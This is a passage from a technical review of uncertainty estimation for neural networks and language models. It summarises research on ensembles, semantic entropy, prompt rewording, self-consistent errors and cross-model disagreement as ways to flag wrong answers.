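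There were exceptions, such as one architecture whose ensemble disagreed much more under the heaviest random noise, but these exceptions followed no pattern across architectures. Xia and Bouganis found much the same for pictures outside the training classes.

Exact Bayesian inference behaves differently from a deep ensemble. When Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process to 25 points from one stretch of a curve, its predictions were more spread out on a neighbouring stretch, even after they accounted for noise. They conclude that the members of a deep ensemble shouldn't be treated as samples from a true posterior. Their test on images doesn't rule out using disagreement to find mistakes, because it compared familiar images with shifted ones, not right answers with wrong ones.

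### The same gain from one larger network

Abe and colleagues also tested whether an ensemble and a larger network improve predictions on different images. They started with a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and compared an ensemble of four with a single wider network. The two had almost the same Brier score, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer collection of similar pictures. Across individual images, the improvements from the ensemble and the wider network had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer pictures.

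Part of this correlation is inevitable because both improvements are measured from the same small network, so both can be large on an image that network got badly wrong. To account for this, the controls compare two single networks, or two ensembles, with similar overall performance. Statistical tests found no difference between these pairs and the original pair, and a second combination of architectures gave the same result.

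An ensemble's gain over its average member exactly equals the variance among its members' predictions, so Abe and colleagues interpret disagreement as an estimate of how much a larger network would improve a prediction. This estimate could still help an operator decide which questions to pass to a stronger model.

They accept that ensembles make better predictions and give better uncertainty estimates than their members, that training one network to match an ensemble can be difficult, and that ensembling is a reliable way to improve a network. But they deny that these benefits are unique to ensembles. Their conclusions apply to neural networks and may not hold for other ensembles, such as random forests.

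### Averaging within groups

Suppose an operator has several ensembles and treats each one's averaged prediction as a single member. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Andreas Kirsch shows that these averages disagree less and less as the ensembles grow. Let p be one network's prediction, p̄_g the average within group g, and p̄ the average over all the networks, with groups of equal size. Adding and subtracting the average entropy of the groups' predictions gives

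H(p̄) − average H(p) = [H(p̄) − average H(p̄_g)] + [average H(p̄_g) − average H(p)].

This is the chain rule for mutual information. The left side is the disagreement among all the networks, the first bracket is the disagreement between groups, and the second is the average disagreement within them.

For example, suppose the two networks in one group give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and the two in another give 0.7 and 0.1. The group averages are 0.6 and 0.4. The mutual information of all four networks is 0.225, of which 0.205 lies within the groups and 0.020 between them. An operator who saw only the two averages would miss about nine-tenths of the disagreement.

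As the groups grow, each group's average approaches the average over all the networks that training could produce. The groups' predictions become identical, so the first bracket falls to zero, although the individual networks disagree as much as before. If the networks are independent, averaging them in groups of 12 divides the variance of the predictions by 12. Mutual information falls by about the same factor when the predictions are close together.

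Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, treating them first as 24 single members, then as 12 pairs, and so on up to two groups of 12. On pictures of house numbers, which the networks had not trained on, mutual information fell as the groups grew. It also became worse at distinguishing these pictures from CIFAR-10, and Kirsch notes that the drop in AUROC was modest but big enough to erase its advantage over simple baselines.

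The number of groups fell as their size rose, so some of the decline in mutual information probably came from the bias of small ensembles. A simpler experiment, in which networks fit a curve to four training points, avoided this problem by using ten groups throughout. Disagreement between groups still fell steadily as each group grew from one network to 64. Random forests showed the same pattern, so the effect isn't specific to neural networks.

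### Wider networks

A similar decline occurs when single networks get wider. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits, multiplying the number of units in each hidden layer by up to 128. The table shows each ensemble's mutual information on new digits and on pictures of clothing, and the AUROC for distinguishing the clothing from the digits.

| Width | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | Accuracy on digits | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, predictive entropy |
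|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 98.0% | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.192 | 98.6% | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| 32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 98.7% | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| 128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 98.5% | 0.848 | 0.851 |

Disagreement fell by about three-quarters on the digits but only by half on the clothing, which helps to explain why the AUROC rose slightly. An operator who kept the threshold chosen for the narrowest networks would not have seen this improvement, and would have flagged fewer pictures of clothing. The ranking itself can also get worse, however. Kirsch cites an earlier study by Fellaji and Pennerath in which detection became significantly worse for wider networks of this type trained on CIFAR-10.

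Kirsch conjectures that a wide network is already an implicit ensemble. Each layer adds up the outputs of many units, which may work like averaging the predictions of many smaller networks. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, with most of the disagreement hidden by the averaging inside each network.

Kirsch also suggests a connection with the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which all random initializations supposedly lead to the same predictions. But in He and colleagues' formula, that happens only if the untrained network's output is zero. Kirsch calls the connection speculative and accepts that something other than implicit ensembling may explain the results.

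Ensembles of smaller networks can also agree too much. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) studied networks of ordinary size that make predictions about connected data, such as roads or molecules. In three classification tasks, ensembles of five gave the correct labels less than 1% more probability than single networks did, compared with about 20% more on classic image benchmarks. Ensembles of ten did no better than ensembles of five.

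In a test on traffic speeds, the ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than a baseline that gave every road the same average speed and range, but its predictions scored worse because it was far too confident. Each layer of these networks combines information from neighbouring points, which smooths out differences between the points. Vieira and colleagues prove a bound that links this smoothing to low disagreement among the members.

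### Extracting members from one network

If a wide network contains an implicit ensemble, it might be possible to recover the hidden disagreement. Kirsch tried this on one of the wide digit classifiers by training ten masks, each switching off some of the units. The training rewarded masks for differing from one another and for keeping the loss low, and left the network's weights unchanged.

The ten sub-models had nearly as much mutual information as ten separately trained networks of the same width, but their predictive entropy was worse at detecting clothing than that of the original network. The experiment also can't show that the disagreement already existed in the original network, because the training deliberately made the masks different.

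Kirsch turned large ImageNet classifiers into ensembles without further training. These networks average information from different parts of a picture just before the final answer, and removing that step gives a separate prediction for each part. Kirsch measured how strongly accuracy changed as the network answered more of the uncertain pictures. With the largest number of sub-models, mutual information did slightly better than the original network's entropy for two architectures and slightly worse for two others. Disagreement between parts of a picture may also just reflect where the object is, since a corner containing only grass gives little evidence of whether the animal in the middle is a tapir.

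### Tests on language models

Kirsch's experiments didn't include language models. The most direct evidence on these comes from *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026), which measured disagreement about the next token (a word or part of a word). They pooled the members' predictions by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities. Their disagreement score is the members' average loss minus the loss of the pooled prediction. This score is close to mutual information when the members' predictions are similar, and using mutual information instead gave similar results.

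Across several families of public models, disagreement was roughly proportional to N^(−γ), where N is the number of weights and γ was between 0.12 and 0.20. Ensembles of models ten times as large therefore disagreed 24% to 37% less. Most of the ensembles whose members differed only in their random choices had fewer than ten billion weights per member, so applying the formula to the largest current models is an extrapolation.

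Experiments measured the decline, but explaining it by implicit ensembling is an inference from image networks. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues offer a different explanation. Disagreement fell faster on easy tokens than on hard ones, so the hard tokens, which models resolve only slowly as they grow, kept the total from falling quickly. The experiments scored single tokens, so it is also an inference that disagreement about whole answers shrinks in the same way, or that the decline affects how well disagreement identifies wrong answers.

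As the models grew, their errors shrank faster than their disagreement. Part of a language model's loss is unavoidable, because most sentences can continue in several ways. For one family, Delphi, disagreement accounted for an estimated 9% of the avoidable loss at 0.4 billion weights and 14% at 9.7 billion. At the larger size, the other 86% remained after the predictions were pooled, and disagreement couldn't reveal it. These shares depend on an uncertain estimate of the unavoidable loss, and the upward trend would reverse if that loss were much lower than estimated.

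Disagreement also became more useful for ranking. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated a model's error at each position in a text by comparing its predictions with those of a stronger model, then fitted a straight line to predict that error from a single score. The table gives the share of the variation in error that each score explained for the largest ensembles tested.

| Model family | Disagreement | One model's entropy |
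|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.351 | 0.265 |
| DataDecide | 0.273 | 0.127 |
| Qwen | 0.536 | 0.096 |
| Delphi | 0.347 | 0.116 |

Entropy probably does badly here because it is high wherever many continuations are reasonable, even if the model has learned all of them. The Qwen result may overstate how well disagreement works, since the ensemble paired a Qwen2.5 model with a Qwen3 model and the stronger reference model was also a Qwen2.5. Their disagreement could partly measure how far the Qwen3 member was from the reference. In very small models that predict text one character at a time, entropy did better than disagreement at every size.

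Most ensembles still predicted ordinary text less well than one larger model with the same total number of weights or the same training compute, but the gap generally narrowed as the models grew. The researchers predict that ensembles of large enough models will do better than the single model. For pairs of Pythia models trained on a fixed amount of data, they estimate that this will take between 3 trillion and 1,600 trillion weights per member.

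Methods that use less compute to make ensemble members reduce disagreement much further. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues copied partly trained character models and finished training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. By their fitted formula, copies that separate halfway through training disagree about 63% less than fully independent models, and copies that separate with a tenth of training left disagree about 82% less. Adapters trained on a late checkpoint disagreed only a quarter to a half as much as full copies that separated at the same point. This supports the earlier suspicion that adapter ensembles stay close together.

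Rewarding the members for disagreeing during training more than doubled their disagreement, but their individual predictions became worse, which cancelled 93% to 106% of the added benefit from pooling.

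## Asking one language model in several ways

Adapters need fewer resources than separate language models, but they still require training and tend to agree too much. Asking one model the same question several times requires no extra training. The answers can differ because the model chooses its words partly at random, or because the operator changes the prompt.

### Grouping answers by meaning

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore produce different answers, or the same answer in different words. To avoid counting different wordings as different answers, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) groups the answers by meaning before computing their entropy. Two answers belong to the same group if a second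 language model judges that each implies the other. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), for example, requires the probability of implication to be above 0.5 in both directions.

One of Farquhar and colleagues' examples is the question of what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. A model sometimes gave the right answer, the mutant protein KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose that ten samples turn out like this:

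| Meaning | Number of answers | Share | −share × ln(share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.306 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| Another protein | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, 0.898 nats. If all ten answers were worded differently, entropy computed from the wordings would be ln 10, or 2.303 nats, even if they all meant the same thing. Semantic entropy would be zero if all ten answers were G12C or if all ten were G12D, so a value of zero does not mean that the answer is correct.

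Farquhar and colleagues tested the score on five sets of questions and six models, sampling ten answers per question. Its average AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without accounting for meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity reached 0.687, although its training used graded answers.

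The grouping can cause false alarms. When a model answered a question about a television launch with "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others, the program put the two answers in separate groups, because the date implies the year but not vice versa.

Longer texts need another step, because one draft of a biography may discuss a person's family while another discusses their job. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and compared them with the original claim.

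The amount of disagreement also depends on the temperature, which controls how random the samples are. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a very small model chose the wrong option, D, with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. At the same temperature, all five samples should almost always have been D, so the two measurements probably used different temperatures.

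When a model chooses between two one-token answers, sampling at a temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T. Odds of 9 to 1 at a temperature of 1 become 81 to 1 at 0.5 and 3 to 1 at 2. The chance that ten samples all give the likelier answer is 35% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 6% at 2. Unanimity at a low temperature is therefore weak evidence that the model has no serious alternative.

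### Changing the wording

If a model strongly favours a wrong answer under one wording, repeating the prompt will mostly repeat the mistake. In *SPUQ*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3, "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" It wrongly answered no, with a probability of 92%. Given four paraphrases, it answered yes to two and no to two, each time with a probability of at least 83%.

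In their method, a language model writes the paraphrases. Alternatively, the program adds meaningless characters, such as extra question marks, or changes the general instruction before the question. It can also raise the temperature. The confidence score is the average similarity between the original answer and the new ones, with more weight on answers from prompts closer to the original. With equal weights, the Jay-Z answer scores 0.50, because two of the four new answers match it.

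Gao and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI and Google on four sets of questions and a set of news summaries. Across the question sets, the method's calibration error was roughly half that of the baselines, which included repeated sampling of the original prompt. On the summaries, ChatGPT's error fell from 0.406 to 0.209. But calibration error depends on the size of the confidence scores, and the researchers chose the method's settings to minimise it on 30 graded answers. Confidence also correlated more strongly with accuracy in most of the tests, which is better evidence that the method is useful for flagging wrong answers. Some of the gain came from raising the temperature rather than from rewording the prompt.

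In *Strength in Numbers*, Portillo Wightman, Delucia and Dredze (2023) tested three language models on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured agreement among a model's answers to many prompts, some written by people and some by a language model. Agreement gave better-calibrated confidence than the probability of the answer to a single prompt. That comparison doesn't show how much repeating the single prompt would have helped.

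Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) make a more direct comparison in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. They tested GPT-3.5 on 200 factual questions and 200 school mathematics problems, and measured the AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

| What changes between answers | Factual questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random draws | 0.638 | 0.882 |
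| The worked examples in the prompt | 0.697 | 0.883 |
| The wording of the question | 0.723 | 0.897 |

Rewording helped on the factual questions, but the gain in mathematics was small enough to be due to chance. Asking the model how confident it was gave 0.704 on the factual questions, almost as good as rewording, but only 0.581 in mathematics.

### Different routes to the same fact

A paraphrase asks for a fact in nearly the same way. Feng, Htut and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, instead use substantially different questions that require the same fact. For example, someone who wants to know the capital of Australia could ask which city a visitor to its parliament should fly to.

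Their method gives five copies of one model a different question each. In each round, a copy sees the question and answer of another copy that disagrees with it, and either keeps or changes its own answer to the original question. The discussion stops when all the copies agree, when no copy has changed its answer for two rounds, or when it reaches a limit. The score is the entropy of the final answers, where a copy that changed its answer r times in R rounds gets a weight proportional to R − r + 1, so copies that changed more often count less. Suppose that after four rounds, four copies agree and have never changed their answer, while a fifth, which changed its answer twice, disagrees with them. The weights are 5, 5, 5, 5 and 3, so the fifth copy's answer has a share of 3/23, and the entropy is 0.387 instead of the 0.500 that equal weights would give.

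Feng and colleagues compared this method with semantic entropy from five samples of the original question. Over five sets of questions, AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.833 for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 0.694 to 0.713 for Llama 3 70B. The largest gain, from 0.694 to 0.836, was for Claude on FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time. There was no gain for Llama on questions with false premises. Combining varied questions with discussion worked better than using either alone. The discussion also changes some answers, so part of the gain in AUROC may come from having different errors to detect.

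The method takes much more computation than drawing five samples, and agreement reached through discussion is not independent evidence. Feng and colleagues checked 50 questions that the model couldn't answer. The copies settled on "I don't know" in 54% of cases, failed to agree in 36%, and agreed on a wrong answer in 10%.

### Why the source of the variation matters

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) says that repeated sampling mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty, and that changing the prompt adds information about epistemic uncertainty. But different prompt changes measure different things.

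| What varies | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|
| Only the random draws | Several answers have a substantial probability under this prompt |
| The wording, with the meaning fixed | The answer depends on the phrasing |
| The interpretation of the question | The question is ambiguous |
| An earlier answer shown in the prompt | A suggestion can sway the model |

Hou and colleagues propose input clarification ensembling, in which a language model writes several clarifications of a question and the model under test answers each clarified version. They then split the entropy of the averaged prediction in the usual way, into mutual information and average entropy, but here the mutual information measures how much the answer depends on the interpretation, which is the question's ambiguity. The average entropy is the uncertainty that remains after clarification, and most of it should come from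 the model's ignorance.

The earlier question about Pac-Man's levels can be clarified in two ways, one with the answer 256 and the other with the answer 21. If the model is certain of the right answer to each clarified question, mutual information is 0.693 and average entropy is zero. If it gives both numbers equal probability under either clarification, the two values are swapped. Repeatedly sampling answers to the original question could produce an even split in both cases, but the system should ask the user what they meant in the first case and look up the answer in the second.

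Hou and colleagues tested whether disagreement between answers to clarified versions of a question could identify ambiguous questions in AmbigQA. This method had an AUROC of 0.717, against 0.549 for semantic entropy and 0.536 for disagreement between answers to prompts with different worked examples. When the clarifications came from the data set instead of a model, the AUROC rose to 0.898, so the main difficulty is working out what is ambiguous about a question.

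Iterative prompting, which Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed in 2024, tests whether a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. The program puts one of the model's answers in the prompt and repeats the question. If the model has learned that heat and oxygen are both valid answers to a question about the fire triangle, adding "heat" to the prompt shouldn't change the probabilities it gives them. If it hasn't learned this, adding "heat" may change them.

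Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and is then shown one of them and asked again. If both answers remain equally likely whichever one it was shown, the mutual information between the earlier and later answers is zero. If it repeats the answer it was shown 90% of the time, the mutual information is 0.368 nats. In Tomov and colleagues' tests, however, the method barely beat guessing on MAQA*. It would also miss a wrong answer that the model gives regardless of which answer it was shown.

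A model's answer can change with the wording of a question even if the model has learned the relevant fact. In the Jay-Z example, we can treat the five wordings as ensemble members and assign the rest of each probability to the opposite answer. The averaged prediction then has an entropy of 0.667, the sum of the average entropy within a wording (0.259) and the mutual information between the wording and the answer (0.408). Most of the uncertainty comes from the phrasing. This doesn't show whether GPT-3 had learned the two birth years, but the operator could ask for them directly. If the answers are stable and settle the comparison, the model probably had the information and failed to use it. If those answers also vary, the model may not have learned the birth years.

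Feng and colleagues looked at questions where all the copies eventually agreed on the right answer, which suggests that the model knew the fact. But between 11% and 33% of the copies' first answers were wrong, depending on the model and the set of questions. In a sample of 45 such cases, the researchers traced 42% to a large change in wording and 22% to a wrong answer that was more popular in that context. Rewording can also change the question itself. A language model judged that about 5% of the reworded questions no longer required the original fact, and disagreement on those would be a false alarm.

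### Errors that one model repeats

None of these methods can flag an error if all the answers match. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often this happens with repeated sampling. They took a model's greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next token, and drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. If the greedy answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing, they counted it as a self-consistent error. For example, when asked for the lightest widely used structural metal, a model always answered aluminium instead of magnesium, a mistake that also appears on websites.

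The table gives their counts for TriviaQA. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Self-consistent errors | Other errors | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,884 | 23,838 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
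| Qwen2.5 14B | 4,837 | 18,475 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,100 | 17,963 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

As models grew, self-consistent errors became more common at first and then roughly levelled off, while other errors fell by more than 60% from the smallest model to the largest. On SciQ, a set of science questions, self-consistent errors also stayed level or rose slightly.

The low temperature probably makes these errors look more fixed than they are. A wrong answer with a 95% chance of appearing in each sample will be in all 15 samples 46% of the time. For a one-token answer with a single alternative, a 95% chance at a temperature of 0.5 corresponds to an 81% chance at a temperature of 1.

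To compare detection methods, Tan and colleagues made two test sets for each model and collection of questions. Both sets had the same numbers of right answers and errors, but the errors were all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other. The ranges below give the AUROC for four models on TriviaQA and SciQ. The probes again predict errors from a model's internal activity.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
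|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe on the same model | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probes on the same model and a second one | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The poor result for semantic entropy is almost inevitable. If every self-consistent error has a semantic entropy of zero, such an error can tie with a right answer but never score higher, so the AUROC is half the share of right answers that also score zero.

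Semantic entropy gets worse at detecting errors overall as self-consistent errors make up a larger share of them. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.52 on self-consistent errors and 0.92 on other errors. With 21% of errors self-consistent, the combined AUROC would be about 0.84. With 32% self-consistent, as for the 70B model, it would be 0.79 even if the two separate figures stayed the same.

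Tan and colleagues added a second model, the verifier, because different models seldom make the same mistake. The verifier reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe examines the verifier's internal activity. The method then takes a weighted average of the two probes' scores. On self-consistent errors, adding the second probe raised the average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86. When the probes were trained on one set of questions and tested on the other, it rose from 0.75 to 0.83. The verifier processes each answer only once, but training the probes requires graded answers.

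Semantic entropy works particularly poorly on questions about common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, which is designed around them, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 with five samples, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. Feng and colleagues found similar values for semantic entropy, 0.57 for Claude and 0.55 for Llama.

### Confident errors about known facts

A model can also be confidently wrong on a question that it consistently answers correctly in another context. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then changed the context and asked them again. One prompt sounded like a child asking for help with a school project. Another described two students taking a test and included deliberate spelling mistakes. The researchers kept the questions that the model now got wrong and measured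 its certainty by the probability of the first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy.

Even with each measure's threshold set to best separate right answers from wrong ones, between 10% and 40% of the errors were on the confident side. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more. Training models to follow instructions made the problem worse. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

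The same confident errors also appeared in both contexts more often than chance would explain. For Llama on TriviaQA, the overlap was 27% when confidence was measured by token probability, compared with about 4% for random sets of errors of the same size.

Sampling the Alice-and-Bob prompt repeatedly would miss many of these errors, but also asking the plain question would expose them, because the model answers that question correctly. Tan and colleagues kept the prompt fixed, so rewording it might also expose some of the self-consistent errors they found. Rewording is less likely to help when the model has learned the wrong fact, as with aluminium.

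### Newer models and reasoning

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested whether a model repeats its mistakes more often when it reasons at length before answering. The test used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion weights. Their reasoning can be switched on or off, so each model had the same weights in both modes. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode.

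The measure is the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem match. If six answers are wrong and split 4–2, it is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 0.47. The results for the 32B model were:

| Problems | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, mathematics | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate science with four options | 0.609 | 0.744 |
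| MMLU-Pro, mixed subjects with ten options | 0.590 | 0.771 |

With reasoning, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons, which covered five sets of problems and both models. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, and the share of problems with fewer than half the answers right fell from 37% to 14% on average. To check whether the remaining errors matched more often simply because they came from harder problems, Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. The increase persisted. Reasoning therefore leaves the operator fewer mistakes to catch, but makes disagreement less likely to reveal those that remain.

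*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* suggests that a low token probability could reveal a wrong answer that a model keeps repeating. Tan and colleagues' results show that this works poorly. Reasoning may make it worse, since a higher probability for the answer predicted that Althoubi's 8B model was right with reasoning off but wrong with reasoning on.

The models in these tests are well behind the leading systems of late 2026. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a somewhat stronger one, GPT-4.1, collecting 50 answers per question. Even when more than 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA-Diamond question agreed, the model was wrong 48% of the time. That figure is approximate because the answers came from students' separate runs, with no record of the exact model versions. Part of the agreement came from the positions of the answer options. When Althoubi shuffled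 them, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%.

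## Comparing the answers of different language models

A second language model can expose an error that the first one keeps repeating. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 70B who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". Nine of its ten answers named Elkie Brooks, and one correctly named Chris Rea. Mixtral 8x7B, a weaker model, named Rea all ten times.

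Different models repeat errors on different questions. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on three sets of factual questions. The share of errors that were hard to detect from agreement among a model's own answers ranged from 16% to 77%, and the same prompt was often hard for one model and easy for another. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues) had already proposed checking a model's answers against both another model's answers and its own answers to reworded questions.

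### Spread within and between models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, sample several answers from the model under test and from a few others. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures the similarity of each pair of answers. It computes three scores:

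within-model spread = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

cross-model spread = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers

difference = cross-model spread − within-model spread.

For the question about the song, two answers can be given a similarity of 1 if they name the same singer and 0 if they don't. Pairing each of Llama's ten answers with all ten, including itself, gives 100 pairs. Both answers name Brooks in 81 pairs and Rea in one, so the within-model spread is 0.18. When each Llama answer is paired with each Mixtral answer, ten of the 100 pairs match, so the cross-model spread is 0.90 and the difference between the spreads is 0.72. Xue and colleagues, who used a graded measure of similarity, got spreads of 0.183 and 0.922.

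Hamidieh and colleagues call the within-model spread aleatoric uncertainty, and the cross-model spread minus the within-model spread epistemic uncertainty. Total uncertainty is the sum of the two, which equals the cross-model spread. Their total score therefore measures only how far a model's answers are from those of other models.

The difference between cross-model spread and within-model spread is less useful when a model's own answers vary. Suppose a model names Rea six times and Brooks four times, while the other models always name Rea. The within-model spread is 0.48 and the cross-model spread is 0.40, so the difference is −0.08, even though the models don't fully agree.

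### Five models on ten tasks

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion weights, each from a different developer: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The ten tasks included factual questions, school mathematics, translation and summaries, with 100 prompts each. To keep the number of samples equal, they computed the within-model spread from ten answers by one model and the cross-model spread from two answers by each of the five. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, graded the answers.

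The table gives the average AUROC over the five models for seven of the tasks.

| Task | Within-model spread | Difference | Cross-model spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions that combine several facts | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA, questions in a conversation | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Translation from German to English | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
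| XSum, summaries of news articles | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Cross-model spread had a higher average AUROC than within-model spread on all ten tasks. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on translation. The HotpotQA gain is the most reliable of the three because every model made at least 29 errors on that task. On CoQA and translation, each model made between three and nine errors, which is too few to estimate AUROC precisely.

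The practical gain on HotpotQA was smaller than one might expect from the rise in AUROC. The models answered about 63% of the questions correctly. Withholding the 20% of answers with the highest within-model spread raised accuracy on the remaining answers to 66.2%, and using cross-model spread instead raised it to 69.2%.

To see whether other models can reveal errors that self-consistency misses, Hamidieh and colleagues combined the tasks and selected the 5% of answers with the lowest within-model spread. Even among these, the difference between models was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. With five models and 100 prompts for each of ten tasks, this group contains only about 250 answers. The difference between models separated right from wrong answers less well where the within-model spread was higher.

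On TriviaQA, comparing one answer from each of five models detected errors better than comparing 20 answers from any one of those models. For Llama, AUROC was 0.89 with the five models and 0.81 with the 20 samples. Adding noise to copies of a single model helped less than using models from different families. Hamidieh says in MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that the team tried many approaches that were more complex, but choosing models from different companies worked best.

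Using five models takes more time or more hardware. Loading and running them in turn on one processor took 392 seconds, compared with 244 seconds for ten samples from one model. Running all five at once on separate processors took about 78 seconds.

Hamidieh and colleagues also tested two larger commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

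### Agreeing when right and scattering when wrong

Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement was more useful where the models had similar strengths. The difference score had a higher AUROC on data sets where the models tended to answer the same questions correctly (a correlation of 0.72), and a lower AUROC on those where a system that always picked the right model would gain the most over the best single model (−0.72).

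Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and never give the same wrong answer, and we flag an answer as a likely error whenever the models disagree. If they are right on the same 60 questions, they disagree only on the other 40, so every flagged answer is wrong. If their successes are independent, both are right on only 36 questions. They disagree on the other 64, and each model is right on 24 of those, so 24 of its 64 flagged answers are false alarms.

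The method therefore works best when models agree on the right answer but give different wrong answers. This often happens on questions with one correct answer. It usually doesn't happen with summaries, because an article can have many good ones. On XSum, the difference score barely beat guessing. Cross-model spread improved the average AUROC, but it did slightly worse than within-model spread for Llama and Qwen, the strongest models on that task.

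The advantage of cross-model spread over within-model spread also depends on the measure of similarity. On TriviaQA, Hamidieh and colleagues replaced the original measure with a model that judges whether one answer implies another, which raised the average advantage from about 0.04 to 0.09.

### Having a verifier read the finished answer

Sampling answers from several models is slow. Gorbett and Jana instead give a verifier model the question and the finished answer from the first model, the generator. The verifier generates no text. In a single pass over the question and answer, it computes probabilities for the next token at every position, including the probability of each token the generator wrote.

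Let p_t be the verifier's probability for the answer's t-th token, H_t the entropy of all its probabilities at that position, and T the number of tokens in the answer. Then

cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p_t)

cross-model entropy = (1/T) Σ H_t.

Perplexity is high when the verifier gives the generator's words a low probability, and entropy is high when the verifier spreads probability across many possible next words. In one of Gorbett and Jana's examples, Llama 3 8B wrongly gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. Suppose the year is one token, and the verifier gives 98% to 1941 and 2% to 1942. Perplexity is 1/0.02, or 50, while entropy is 0.10. If the verifier instead gives 25% to each of four years, including 1942, perplexity falls to 4 and entropy rises to 1.39.

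With a one-token answer, cross-model entropy doesn't depend on which answer the generator gives. In the example, it would be 0.10 whether the generator wrote 1941 or 1942, because the verifier assigns its probabilities before it receives the year. In this case, the entropy measures the verifier's uncertainty about the question, not whether the two models disagree.

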